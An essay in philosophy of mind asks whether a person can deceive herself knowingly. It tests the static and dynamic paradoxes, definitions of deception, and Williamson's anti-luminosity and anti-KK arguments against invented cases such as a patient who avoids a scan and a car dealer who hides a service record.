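# Knowing Self-Deception: Whether a Reasoner Can Know Its Own Evidence, Motives and Beliefs Well Enough to Deceive Itself Knowingly

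## The problem of being both deceiver and deceived

Self-deception is acquiring or keeping a belief under the influence of a wish, a fear or some other motive, despite evidence against it. People readily attribute it to one another, for example to a husband who sees no sign of his wife's affair, or a parent who finds an innocent explanation for everything in a teenager's room. Philosophers agree on little beyond that outline, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) treats even the definition and the standard examples as controversial. Much of the trouble comes from the word itself, because someone who deceives another person usually knows what she is doing, and it is far from obvious that anyone could deceive herself as knowingly.

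In an invented case, Nora has had worrying symptoms for some weeks and badly wants to be well. When she looks her symptoms up in the evenings, she reads the pages that put them down to tiredness or a passing infection and closes the ones that mention anything more serious. Her doctor has offered her a scan that would settle the matter, but she has twice found a reason to put it off. When friends ask, she sincerely tells them that she is fine.

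Nora knows that she has the symptoms, that a scan is on offer and that she has not had it. She does not know whether she is ill. She has no diagnosis to hide from herself, because no doctor has given her one and she never privately concluded that something was wrong. The case leaves open whether she knows that her symptoms count against her being well, and whether she realises that her wish to be well steers her reading or that her reading and her delays are misleading her. She could even be wrong about what she believes.

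### The traditional model and its two paradoxes

Philosophers have traditionally approached such cases through deception between two people. A deceives B when A knows, or at least truly believes, that some claim p is false, and intentionally gets B to believe p. On the traditional model self-deception is the same thing, except that A and B are one person. The model has its attractions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. It separates self-deception from mere error, since the self-deceiver does not come by her false belief by accident, and it explains why people hold her responsible for it. But it also leads to two paradoxes, which Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, traces to two separate assumptions. The static paradox starts from the assumption that a deceiver knows the truth:

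1. A deceives B into believing p only if A knows or truly believes that p is false.
2. If A succeeds, B believes p.
3. In self-deception A is B, so the self-deceiver believes that p is false and also believes p.
4. She believes both at the same time.
5. Nobody can believe a claim and its denial at the same time.

It would follow that nobody can deceive herself, but steps 4 and 5 are both open to doubt. Step 4 does not follow from the earlier steps, which would allow a person to start out disbelieving p and end up believing it. It seems plausible because in ordinary deception the liar still knows the truth while the victim believes the lie. As for step 5, Baghramian and Nicholson point out in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception* that it is a contradiction to say that someone believes p and does not believe p, but only very odd to say that she believes p and also believes not-p. The philosopher Donald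 Davidson made use of this difference. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, he distinguished believing each of two contradictory propositions from believing the contradiction formed by joining them, and he thought a person could do the former as long as she kept the two apart.

On the traditional model, the self-deceiver makes herself believe p because she believes that p is false. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, argues that the real difficulty is this causal link between the two beliefs. Some theories of mind allow people to hold contradictory beliefs, but in Krstić's view none of them explains how one such belief could bring about the other in this way.

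The dynamic paradox concerns the process of deceiving, and it starts from the assumption that deceiving is intentional:

1. Whoever deceives someone does so intentionally.
2. Whoever does something intentionally does it knowingly.
3. So whoever deceives herself knows that she is doing so, and knows how.
4. A deceptive plan fails on a victim who knows of it.
5. In self-deception the victim is the deceiver, so she knows of the plan.

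The plan therefore fails. Step 2 brings in self-knowledge and needs its own argument. Mele says only that philosophers often hold it. José Luis Bermúdez, who thinks that self-deceivers do act intentionally, rejects it. According to Baghramian and Nicholson, he accepts it for simple acts such as knocking on a door, but thinks that a person can lose touch with a long-range intention while still carrying it out. Step 4 generalises from cases with two people and may not hold for self-deception. A victim who finds out that a speaker is lying learns that the speaker thinks the claim is false, but if Nora notices that she reads selectively, she learns only that her reading is a poor guide to her health, not that she is ill.

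The static paradox does not arise for Nora, because she does not believe that she is ill. She can still have a motive for deceiving herself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Annette Barnes thinks that self-deception arises from "anxious desires", in which a person wants something to be so and is uncertain whether it is. Nora has such a desire. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats the requirement that self-deception be intentional as separable from the requirement that the self-deceiver know the truth at some level.

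The knowledge requirement is a weaker condition that drops the demand that a self-deceiver know the truth. To deceive herself knowingly, she must still know her evidence, her motive and her deceptive tactic. The dynamic paradox still threatens anyone who meets this requirement, because she knows her own tactic.

### Three replies

A few philosophers, including Mary Haight and David Kipp, conclude that self-deception does not exist. Most try to avoid that conclusion. Intentionalists hold that self-deceivers deceive themselves intentionally, and they separate the deceiver from the deceived by a division in the mind or by time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an official who destroys the records of her illegal acts and forges diary entries, expecting to forget that she did so. A year later she reads the entries and believes herself innocent. She is never aware of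 the plan and deceived by it at the same time. Nora's case is very different, because she is misled, if she is misled at all, while she is doing the misleading.

Deflationists deny that self-deception requires an intention to deceive. In Mele's version, a person's desire biases how she gathers and weighs evidence, which leads her to a false belief. She never intended to deceive herself and never believed the truth, so she has no deceptive plan to discover, and neither paradox arises.

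Krstić (2025) objects in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* that this reduces self-deception to a kind of mistake, and that misleading someone by mistake is not deceiving her. On his functional account, behaviour is deceptive when its function is to mislead, whether or not anyone intends it to. A snake that plays dead deceives predators without planning to, and people may deceive themselves in a similar way.

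Ordinary usage does not settle which of these replies is right. In *Self-Deception*, Isern-Mas and Hannikainen (2025) report experiments in which people treated features such as intent, a change of belief and a motive as sufficient for self-deception but not necessary. So it seems better to examine each kind of self-knowledge separately than to argue about what the word means.

### What Nora might know about herself

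Nora's evidence is the information she has that bears on whether she is ill, including her symptoms, what she has read, and the fact that her doctor thought a scan worth offering. She could know all of this and still not see whether it suggests that she is ill. Mele points out that a person who gathers evidence selectively may end up with evidence that really does favour the welcome belief, although other evidence within easy reach favours the opposite. If Nora's reading has had that effect, an honest review of what she has read would only reassure her, and she would have to know how she came by it to see what was wrong.

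That would be knowledge of her tactic, meaning whatever she does that misleads her. She controls which information reaches her by reading only the reassuring pages and putting off the scan. If she blamed a new pain on the mattress, she would be interpreting information she already had. She certainly knows that she has put off the scan, but she may not know that putting it off keeps her misled. Mele describes a twelve-year-old girl, Beth, whose father has died. Beth intentionally lingers over photographs of the two of them playing and turns her mind away from the many times he left her behind to play ball with her brothers. She comes to believe, falsely, that she was the person he loved most. She need not intend to deceive herself, though, and it may never occur to her that she is doing so.

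A person can likewise know that she has a motive without knowing what it leads her to do. A motive here is the desire, fear or interest that explains why a person seeks or keeps a belief. Nora knows that she wants to be well, but she may not know that this wish explains her choice of reading. Mele imagines a woman, Ann, who wants her parents' love and thinks that they would love her if she were a successful lawyer. She enrols in law school for that reason. Although she is fully aware of the desire, she believes that she is enrolling solely because she wants to be a lawyer.

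Finally, a person may be wrong about what she believes. She may sincerely say that she is well and still not believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ellen, who says that she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results, ignores her teacher's email about her performance and feels a flash of dread at the thought of opening it. Some philosophers conclude that people like Ellen do not believe what they say, but only believe that they believe it. Nora's postponed scan is a reason to suspect the same of her. The knowledge requirement does not include knowing what one believes, but someone who is wrong about what she believes may also be wrong about whether she is deceived.

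First-person access is any way a reasoner, whether a person or a language model, can find out about its own mental or internal states. Nora can tell that she is worried without watching how she behaves. She can also look through her browser history, see that every page she finished was a comforting one, and infer that she was looking for comfort. Both are first-person access, but anyone with her laptop could draw the same conclusion from the history. Privileged access is first-person access that outside observers lack, or that is more reliable than theirs. People commonly assume that they have it for their worries and pains. It is much less clear whether they have it for their motives, and a sister who has known Nora for forty years might judge Nora's motives better than Nora does.

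Being fallible about one's own mind is also different from being ignorant of it. Someone with ordinary eyesight can be wrong about what is in front of her, but she nearly always knows what is there. Similarly, a fallible person can know her own motives and so meet the knowledge requirement. Evidence that people sometimes misjudge their motives therefore does not show that Nora is ignorant of hers. A person can also be ignorant without being mistaken. Ann has a false belief about why she enrolled, while Nora may never have asked herself why she closes some pages and finishes others.

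### Error, wishful thinking and deliberate ignorance

Suppose that the clinic mixed up two files and told Nora she was healthy. Her false belief would be an error rather than self-deception, because nothing she did or wished would explain it. In self-deception, a motive must help explain the belief. It is less clear whether the belief must be false. Mele holds that a person is deceived in believing a claim only if the claim is false. On his view, if Nora is in fact healthy, she is not deceived in believing that she is, though he allows that there may still be self-deception in such a case. Krstić requires only that she end up misled about the matter, and he means this to cover beliefs that are true but unjustified.

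Wishful thinking is harder to distinguish from self-deception, because there too a desire produces the belief. For Baghramian and Nicholson, a wishful thinker believes without supporting evidence, whereas a self-deceiver believes against the weight of the evidence. If Nora had no symptoms and simply assumed she would never fall ill, that would be wishful thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bermúdez makes intention the difference, while Kent Bach and Mark Johnston require the self-deceiver to recognise the evidence against her belief. On Mele's view, she need only have stronger counterevidence than a wishful thinker does, whether or not she recognises it. The choice matters here because Bach and Johnston make some knowledge of one's own evidence a requirement for self-deception, and Mele does not. Lynch (2026) returns to the question in *From Wishful Thinking to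 Self-Deception*, using a real-life case.

Deliberate (or wilful) ignorance is choosing not to find out. Putting off the scan looks like a clear case. If Nora said that she would rather not know, and formed no view about her health, she would not have misled anyone, including herself. Krstić concedes that deliberate ignorance and self-deception can be hard to tell apart, since a person under stress may turn away from something unpleasant, and the function of turning away need not be to mislead.

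Nora, though, goes on to believe that she is well. Richard Holton has argued that even this is not enough for self-deception, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. If her belief is false and she holds it because of her biased reading, but she would readily admit to skipping the grim pages because they would spoil a belief she cherishes, Holton would call her wilfully ignorant and not self-deceived. He thinks that self-deceivers must have false beliefs about themselves, and she makes no mistake about herself.

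If Holton is right, knowing self-deception is impossible by definition. But his example assumes that a person could see her motive and her tactic clearly and still keep the false belief, which is what the dynamic paradox makes so hard to understand. What to call her is partly a choice about words, and that choice doesn't settle whether her belief would survive what she knows about it.

A person can deceive herself knowingly only if she can get the relevant knowledge and still hold the false belief once she has it. Which of her evidence, motive, tactic and belief can Nora know, and which would end the deception if she knew it?

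## What a deceiver has to know

This section starts with what people have to know to deceive each other, then asks what Nora would have to know to deceive herself knowingly. The Oxford English Dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) objects that this definition is far too broad. Under it, a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive anyone who looked at it. Steffi would also deceive Paul if she told him about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and unintentionally left him expecting a talk on C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers therefore hold that deceiving has to be intentional, and use "misleading" for causing false beliefs, intentionally or not.

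James Edwin Mahon and Thomas Carson disagree about what the deceiver has to know. For Mahon, A deceives B when A intentionally causes B to acquire or keep a false belief, knows or truly believes that the belief is false, and causes it by bringing about evidence on which B bases the belief. On Carson's weaker definition, A deceives B into believing p when A intentionally causes B to believe p, p is false, and A does not believe that p is true.

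The definitions differ on whether someone who has no opinion about p can deceive another person about it. Van Fraassen (1985), in *The Peculiar Effects of Love and Desire*, gives the example of a dangerous bridge. The speaker does not know that it is dangerous, and he has no evidence that makes it more likely to be unsafe than safe. But it would suit him if his listener thought it safe, so he persuades the listener that it is. Van Fraassen has no doubt that this is deception. In an example of Annette Barnes's, Alyce puts a fake rabbit in a garden where a shy real one lives, so that Evelyn is bound to think she is seeing a rabbit, whether she sees the real one or the fake. Evelyn rings up to say she is looking at a rabbit. She is looking at the fake, but Alyce has no way of knowing that. Mahon does not think such cases force him to change his definition.

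### The seller and the service record

Suppose that a dealer has just taken a used car in part exchange and has not looked it over, so he does not know whether it is sound. He finds its service record in the glovebox and locks it in a drawer without reading it, because he thinks it can only put people off. The next customer is a first-time buyer who does not know that cars come with service records. She looks the car over, finds nothing wrong, decides that it is sound and buys it, although the gearbox is failing.

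By Carson's definition, the dealer deceived the customer if he hid the folder to make her think the car was sound. By Mahon's definition he did not, because he had no belief that it was unsound. If the gearbox had been fine, he would not have deceived her by either definition, because her belief would have been true. So by Carson's definition, whether the dealer's conduct is deception depends on the condition of a gearbox he has never inspected. This is less odd than it sounds, because "deceive" is a success verb, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and whether someone succeeds often depends on things he doesn't know about.

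Hiding the folder would not be enough to deceive the customer. If she had bought the car for parts and formed no view of its condition, the dealer would only have kept her ignorant of it. The encyclopedia entry separates ignorance from deception by contrasting not knowing the capital of Estonia with thinking that it is Riga. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, however, count preventing someone from acquiring a true belief as a kind of deception.

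Mahon's condition about evidence causes further trouble. On this view, Andrew does not deceive Ben if he convinces him that there are vampires in England by getting him to read somebody else's book, but he does if he wrote the book in order to convince him. The dealer removed a genuine record and forged nothing, so he would not count as a deceiver. That seems arbitrary, because a customer who sees the car without its record is not much better placed than one who sees a forged record that omits the repairs. Nora would not count as deceiving herself either, since she wrote none of the pages she reads.

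The customer's inexperience matters to the example. An experienced buyer might have assumed that the dealer had shown her all the paperwork he had, which he would have known was false. He would then have deceived her on Mahon's definition too, though about the paperwork and not the car. An ignorant seller may seem like a deceiver partly because we assume he knows the buyer has a false belief of this kind. A customer who never thinks about records has no such belief, so the verdict that the dealer deceived her is a little less secure, though still plausible.

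### What Mele told his son

If a deceiver need not know that the belief he causes is false, he may not need to know anything. Mele, the leading deflationist, once told his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk, but they were not there. Mele says that in one sense of the word he deceived his son, although he believed what he said and did not mean to deceive him.

Krstić replies that Mele misled his son by mistake and so did not deceive him. He relies on J. L. Austin's distinction between mistakes and accidents. A man who shoots his neighbour's donkey because he took it for his own has made a mistake. If he aims at his own donkey, but it moves as he fires and he hits his neighbour's, that is an accident. Mele wanted his son to believe that the keys were on the desk, so it was no accident that he did. The mistake was that the belief was false. He compares Mele to someone who says that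 Sydney is the capital of Australia because he thinks it is. Krstić argues that a mistake is a failure, whereas a person who deceives someone has succeeded at something.

This dispute is partly about the word "deceive", which philosophers use differently. Chisholm and Feehan, for instance, also allow unintentional deception. But the father and the dealer differ however the word is used. Neither knows that the belief he causes is false, but the father would have said something else if he had looked at the desk first, while the dealer has knowingly arranged things so that the customer will think the car is sound whatever state it is in. Even if Mele is right that the father deceived his son, the father did not do so knowingly.

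### The knowledge requirement

We can work out what the dealer has to know by removing parts of his knowledge and seeing when he stops being a knowing deceiver. If he had mistaken the folder for a bundle of old parking tickets and thrown it out, the customer would have been just as badly informed, but the dealer would not have known that he was withholding anything relevant to the car. If he had known what the folder was but locked it away for safe keeping, without considering what a customer might conclude without it, he would have misled her without realising it. In both cases he lacks something that a knowing deceiver has, but it is not knowledge of the gearbox.

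It is less clear that a deceiver has to know his motive. The dealer has to know what he wants the customer to believe, but he need not know why he wants her to believe it. He might think he wants the commission when he really wants to outsell his brother, and he would still be deceiving her knowingly. So the comparison with deceiving other people gives little support to the idea that a knowing deceiver must know her own motives. Motive matters here because, in self-deception, a wish or a fear has to help explain the belief. Someone might sensibly skip alarming medical pages because they dwell on rare diseases. If Nora wrongly thinks this is her reason, she may know exactly which pages she skips and still not know that she is doing anything other than reading carefully.

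The knowledge requirement therefore consists of three separate conditions, on evidence, motive and tactic. A person can meet all three without knowing, or believing, that p is false. So the condition on tactic cannot require her to know that her tactic has given her a false belief, since she cannot know this without knowing whether p is true. She can still know that the tactic makes her more confident of p than her evidence warrants, and that it would do so whether or not p were true.

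This statement is a reconstruction from cases like the dealer's. Van Fraassen comes closest to it. After the bridge example, he says he expects that some self-deceivers neither knew the truth nor recognised it as the most likely possibility. He mainly requires that a self-deceiver be culpable of persuading himself by "epistemically unfair means or practices". But people can be to blame for unfair reasoning that they failed to notice, so his condition doesn't require the self-deceiver to know what she is doing, as the knowledge requirement does. Van Fraassen admits that his condition leaves the boundary with wishful thinking unclear, and suggests that wishful thinking may be a limiting case of self-deception.

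### What happens to the two paradoxes

The static paradox arises only if the deceiver knows or truly believes that p is false. Nora can be completely unaware of her diagnosis and still meet all three conditions.

Carson's definition would not have been enough on its own. Applied to one person at one time, it requires someone who does not believe p, as deceiver, and does believe p, as deceived. That is a contradiction, which is worse than the pair of opposed beliefs that Mahon's definition would produce, although Jordan argues in *Literal self-deception* that taking self-deception literally does not commit people to the contradiction. It would also disappear if the person met the two conditions at different times. Nora had no opinion about her health when she began reading, and she formed one later. But then only her first few evenings could count as deceptive. Once she believed that she was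 well, she would no longer meet Carson's condition, even though she kept closing the same kind of page for the same reason. The knowledge requirement avoids this result because it can be met whether or not the deceiver already believes p.

Requiring the deceiver to know her tactic, but not the truth, leaves the dynamic paradox in place and in one respect makes it harder to escape. Bermúdez avoided the paradox by denying that people always know what they are intentionally doing, but this requirement rules out that reply. Her ignorance of the truth doesn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that even a bare intention to acquire a belief for reasons unconnected with the evidence seems unlikely to succeed if the person is directly aware of it.

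If the dealer's customer found out about the drawer, she would still not know that the gearbox is failing, but she would probably ask for the folder. If Nora knows her own tactic, she is like a customer who knows about the drawer and has its key.

### Lying to oneself about what one already believes

An argument about lying suggests that Nora could still deceive herself even once she believes that she is well. Krstić (2023), in *Lying to others, lying to yourself, and literal self-deception*, starts from the consensus that nobody can deceive herself by lying, because a liar has to assert what she believes is false and nobody can make herself believe something that she already believes is false. Krstić rejects the first assumption, arguing that a person can lie by asserting something that she confidently believes is true.

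The argument depends on a difference between believing and judging. In his later book, Krstić describes this liar as someone who believes the claim she asserts but judges it to be false, without that judgement being a belief. *Lying by Asserting What You Believe is True* defends the possibility with the example of delusion. On this account, a deluded person can consciously believe something and at the same time judge it to be false. For instance, a man might be convinced that a stranger has replaced his wife and also judge, when he considers the matter, that this has not happened.

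Such a person can deceive herself without exchanging one belief for another, because belief comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Suppose a novelist has a credence of 0.7 that her new book is good. She reads the reviews and judges that it is bad, but her credence stays at 0.7. She then tells herself every morning that the book is brilliant, and after a month her credence has risen to 0.9. If the book is bad, she is now further from the truth than when she started, and she could have intended that.

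Krstić thinks this explains why some self-deceivers seem tense, or seem to know the truth deep down, but he calls it a rather rare kind of self-deception. It also depends on separating judgement from belief, which many people will want to resist. They may say that the novelist does not really believe in her book, or that she has not really judged it to be bad. It does not fit Nora well either, because she has not judged that she is ill. The novelist comes much closer to knowing the truth than the knowledge requirement demands.

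The argument's point about degrees, which does not depend on the account of lying, does apply to Nora. Lynch, in *On the “Tension” Inherent in Self-Deception*, reaches a similar view from the deflationist side, proposing that the self-deceiver has an unwarranted degree of conviction rather than an unwarranted belief. If Nora is already fairly confident that she is well, another evening of reading comforting pages can still make her more confident than is warranted, at least if she does not allow for how she chose them.

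### Deception or recklessness

Nora can meet all three conditions without knowing whether she is ill. One evening she has her symptoms and the doctor's offer of a scan in mind, and she knows that both bear on the question. She closes a page about tumours, aware that she is doing so because she wants to be well. She also knows that if she goes on like this, she will feel sure of her health whether or not she is healthy.

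If she did not connect her symptoms with illness, she would fail the condition on evidence, and her calm would come from ordinary ignorance. She would fail the condition on motive if she thought she had closed the page because it was badly written. And if she knew she was looking for comfort but assumed that the pages she finished gave a fair picture, she would not know her tactic. In the last two cases she might well be deceiving herself, but not knowingly.

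Even if Nora meets every condition, she may not be a deceiver. Someone who sides with Mahon can say that she is only reckless with her own beliefs. A reckless driver knows that he might hit someone and drives on, but he does not intend to hit anyone. Similarly, Nora knows that she might be wrong about her health, but she would be delighted to be right. The fullest version of Mele's sufficient conditions for self-deception, as given in the encyclopedia article on self-deception, includes a conscious belief that the welcome claim has a significant chance of being false, a state of mind very close to the driver's.

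The comparison with the driver is not exact, however. He just fails to slow down, and does nothing to make a collision more likely to go unnoticed or unprevented. A merely reckless dealer would have told the customer the car was fine without checking, and left the folder in the glovebox. The dealer in the example locked away the folder, the one thing that might have corrected the customer, and Alyce put out the fake rabbit, so that the belief would come about whatever the facts were. Nora resembles the dealer and Alyce more than the driver, because she avoids the things that could change her mind.

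Mahon's side can reply that aiming at a belief regardless of its truth is not aiming at a false belief, so anyone who thinks that deceivers must aim at falsehood will not count the dealer as one. Davidson suggests a position in between. As Krstić reports it, the unwelcome thought that starts self-deception may be only that one ought rationally to believe the claim one is avoiding. A person who thinks this does more than run a risk, because she resists a conclusion that she takes her own evidence to support. But Nora may not think even that, since her symptoms could be ambiguous and she could know that they are.

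The dealer does know that the customer has poor grounds for her confidence, and this may be a better reason than the state of the gearbox for calling him a deceiver. Van Fraassen says that in the clearest cases of self-deception we can tell the person that she knew all along, or that she would have had to acknowledge the truth if she had faced the issue honestly. If Nora faced the issue honestly, she would learn that she has no right to be so sure she is well, but not that she is ill.

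But if Nora meets all three conditions, she does know how good her grounds are. Deceiving herself about them would bring back the static paradox, because she would have to know that they are poor and also believe that they are good. She can avoid this only by staying confident that she is well without believing that her grounds are good, as a mother may feel sure that her missing son is alive while admitting that she has no evidence for it. Whether Nora could do this depends on how well she can tell what her evidence supports.

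## Knowing one's own evidence

A person may fail to know what evidence she has, or she may know what it is and misjudge what it supports. Nora remembers falling asleep at a birthday party six weeks ago, but if a doctor asked her when the tiredness began, she might sincerely say last week. She would then have evidence that she does not realise she has. Or she might know that she has been tired for six weeks but think this is normal. To meet the knowledge requirement, she must know both what her evidence is and what it supports.

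In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that honest reflection is sometimes not enough for people to know what evidence they have, or even something as simple as whether they feel cold.

### The cold morning

Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone in it is in a position to know that she is, meaning that she will know if she does what she can to find out. Being in debt is not luminous, because a person can owe money without being able to find out. Feeling cold seems as likely to be luminous as any other condition.

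Imagine a woman who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold. The change is so gradual that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next, and her confidence that she feels cold drains away just as gradually. Williamson argues that these four claims about her cannot all be true:

1. Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she feels cold.
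2. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
3. She feels cold at dawn.
4. She does not feel cold at noon.

She feels cold at dawn, so by the first claim she knows that she feels cold. By the second, she still feels cold a millisecond later. If dawn is at six, repeating these two steps about twenty million times leads to the false conclusion that she feels cold at noon. The last two claims are part of the story. If feeling cold is luminous, the first claim must hold, because she is paying full attention. Williamson rejects the first claim.

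Williamson defends the second claim on the grounds that knowledge has to be safe from error. This reason is separate from the reasoning in the old puzzle that the claim resembles, in which losing a single hair never makes a man bald, so nobody ever goes bald. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, illustrates safety with someone who looks at the window and believes that it is raining. It is, but what they see is a picture of rain on a screen that a prankster has put up outside. They do not know that it is raining, because they would have believed it just the same if the rain had stopped a moment before. Now take the last millisecond at which the woman feels cold. If she believes then that she feels cold, she could very easily have believed it a millisecond later, when it was false, so her true belief is too lucky to be knowledge. The argument does not depend on "cold" being a vague word.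 If we stipulated that feeling cold means having at least 100 units of some sensation, she still could not know that she felt cold when she had exactly 100.

The same reasoning applies to any condition that a person can leave gradually enough. Williamson applies it to being in pain, having a particular piece of evidence, and being rational in believing something. It would also apply to Nora's tiredness, which came on gradually. If he is right, there was probably a day when she was already unusually tired but could not have known it, however honestly she considered the question. She was not deceiving herself that day. But the argument concerns only cases close to the boundary, and someone who falls asleep at parties is well past it.

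### Whether belief can keep pace with feeling

Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, finds it plausible that knowledge must be safe, but denies that this supports the second claim. Safety rules out false beliefs in similar cases. Once the woman has stopped feeling cold, she has a false belief only if she still believes that she feels cold. If her belief ended at the exact moment the feeling did, her last belief would be safe. Williamson cannot exclude this by assuming that whatever she believes at one moment she also believes a millisecond later, because then she would still believe at noon that she feels cold. Many defenders of luminosity think that feelings and beliefs about them are bound together, at least in someone who has considered the matter carefully, and assuming that they are wrong would beg the question.

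Srinivasan replies that even a true belief is unsafe if it could easily have been false. People who believe something in one situation are disposed to believe it in very similar ones. If someone thinks that a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot of marbles, she is disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. Even if the woman happened to stop believing that she felt cold at the exact millisecond she stopped feeling cold, she could easily have gone on believing it a little longer. This version of the argument rests on an empirical claim about people, and Srinivasan grants that some possible creature might be built differently.

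This reply still assumes that what someone feels can differ from what she believes she feels. Williamson has a further argument for those who deny this, based on confidence. A millisecond after the woman stops feeling cold, she is almost as confident as before that she feels cold, even if she is no longer quite confident enough to believe it. He concludes that her earlier confidence was not reliable enough for knowledge.

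Berker thinks this standard is too strict. He imagines measuring felt cold in "freezons". Over the morning the woman's feeling falls from 50 freezons to −50, and her confidence that she feels cold falls in step with it, from 1 to 0. She believes she feels cold as long as her confidence is above 0.8, and she feels cold as long as she is above 30 freezons, so she stops believing it at the same moment she stops feeling cold. Berker finds it absurd to call her unreliable. He compares her to a light that turns red when a room gets too hot. No real light changes colour instantly, but we would still be right to rely on such a light.

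But a person like this would be a poor judge, as Srinivasan points out with the example of Henry, who watches glasses fill with water. His confidence that a glass is at least half full always matches how full it is, so when it is a fifth full, he is 20 per cent confident that it is at least half full, although anyone can see that it isn't. Srinivasan's better judge, Henrietta, watches glasses drain. Her confidence that a glass is at least half empty stays near zero until it almost is, then climbs steeply to 80 per cent, at which point she believes it. Just before that, she is 79 per cent confident of something false and has some tendency to act on it. Srinivasan thinks this prevents her from knowing a moment later that the glass is half empty.

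That verdict is harder to accept, because someone who comes close to believing something while it is false, but holds back until it is true, seems to be judging rather well. In *Some Problems with the Anti‐Luminosity‐Argument*, Vanrie (2020) argues that nobody, including Srinivasan, has yet produced a successful version of the argument. Srinivasan's point about dispositions seems stronger than her point about confidence, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that feeling cold partly consists in believing that one feels cold.

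The outcome matters less for Nora than it might seem. Berker defends a close tie between certain facts and what a person believes about them after reflecting as well as she can. He is willing to include facts about what it is rational to believe. But Nora closes the page before thinking it through, so even Berker's view does not guarantee that she is right about what her evidence supports.

### Knowing without knowing that one knows

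Many philosophers once accepted the KK principle, that whoever knows something knows that she knows it. The principle has trivial exceptions, since people know many things without ever having considered whether they know them. Williamson objects that even someone who knows something and considers whether she knows it may not be in a position to know that she does.

Replacing "feels cold" with "knows that she feels cold" turns the cold morning example into an argument against the KK principle. At dawn the woman knows that she feels cold, and by noon she no longer knows it, so there is a last moment at which she knows it. If she believes at that moment that she knows, she could easily have believed the same a millisecond later, when she no longer knew. Her belief that she knows is therefore unsafe, so she knows that she feels cold without knowing that she knows it. Ramachandran argues in *Anti-luminosity*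 that Williamson's argument about feeling cold fails, but still finds a counterexample to the KK principle.

A person may know something even when her own evidence makes it unlikely that she knows it. Williamson's *Very Improbable Knowing* (2013) reworks an example from his *Improbable Knowing* (2011), in which someone looks from a distance at an unmarked clock with one hand. Suppose that the hand can stop only at whole minutes, and that she can tell its position only to within a minute. If the hand is at minute 20, she knows only that it is at 19, 20 or 21. Whether she can know that she knows this depends on what she would have known if the hand had been at 19 or 21.

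| Where the hand is | Where it could be, for all she knows | Does she know that it is from 19 to 21? |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18, 19 or 20 | No |
| 20 | 19, 20 or 21 | Yes |
| 21 | 20, 21 or 22 | No |

She knows that the hand is from 19 to 21 only if it is exactly at 20. Her evidence leaves three equally likely positions, so on that evidence the chance that she knows is 1/3. In general, if she cannot rule out positions up to h steps away on either side, the chance is 1/(2h + 1). If the hand could stop at any second, there would be 60 such positions on each side, and the chance would be 1/121, or less than one per cent.

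This calculation treats a person's evidence as everything she knows and assumes, unrealistically, that she knows exactly how good her eyesight is. If she is slightly unsure how good it is, the chance could be higher, but Williamson argues that it would not rise much above one half. Another objection is that the model always puts the true position at the centre of the range she cannot rule out, whereas someone reading a real dial might have the impression that the hand was at 21 when it was at 20. McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, argues that an ideal reasoner makes only random errors, and that David Christensen and Adam Elga overlooked this when they adapted the clock for arguments about rational belief.

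If the KK principle is false, the knowledge requirement is easier to meet. Nora has to know her evidence, motive and tactic, but she does not have to know that she knows them. She could then deceive herself knowingly and sincerely deny it, and her own evidence might even support her denial. But the clock example explains only how people miss small differences. It would be surprising if Nora's limited powers of discrimination kept her from seeing that a doctor who offers a scan has some reason to.

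### Evidence about one's own judgement

When people misjudge what their evidence supports, the cause is often tiredness, drink or partiality, and they sometimes have evidence of this. Such evidence is called higher-order evidence because it is about how well one has judged one's other evidence. Christensen (2021) gives the example of a parent who learns that he is biased towards his own children and so is likely to overrate their achievements. In a much-discussed case, a pilot works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport. She then hears that she is probably short of oxygen, which makes people reason badly while they feel clear-headed. The instrument readings have not changed, and her calculation may be correct, but it seems reckless for her to keep trusting it.

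Nora also has higher-order evidence, and it points in both directions. Her sister might tell her that she has always been too cheerful about her health. But Nora might also remember the night she rushed to hospital with what turned out to be indigestion, and conclude that she tends to make too much of her symptoms. That would be a legitimate reason to worry less, but also a convenient one. So modesty about one's own judgement does not always protect a person from self-deception, and can even be a way of explaining the symptoms away.

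Philosophers disagree about how far such evidence should change a person's mind. In *Epistemic Akrasia* (2014), Sophie Horowitz describes a detective, Sam, who has worked through the night and concluded that Lucy is the thief. His evidence does support this. His colleague Alex reminds him that his late-night reasoning was sloppy nine of the last ten times, so his evidence probably doesn't support Lucy's guilt. Leon's *Has Horowitz Split Level-Splitting?* sets out three verdicts on what Sam should do. He could become less sure that Lucy did it. He could stay sure both that she did it and that his evidence supports it. Or he could stay sure that she did it but accept that his evidence probably doesn't support this, which philosophers call level-splitting.

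If Sam splits levels, he is epistemically akratic, meaning that he believes something while believing that he shouldn't. The term comes from akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement. His position is strange because, if he thinks his evidence doesn't support Lucy's guilt, he can hardly explain how he found the right culprit, except by luck. Horowitz holds that such a state is usually irrational, though she allows exceptions.

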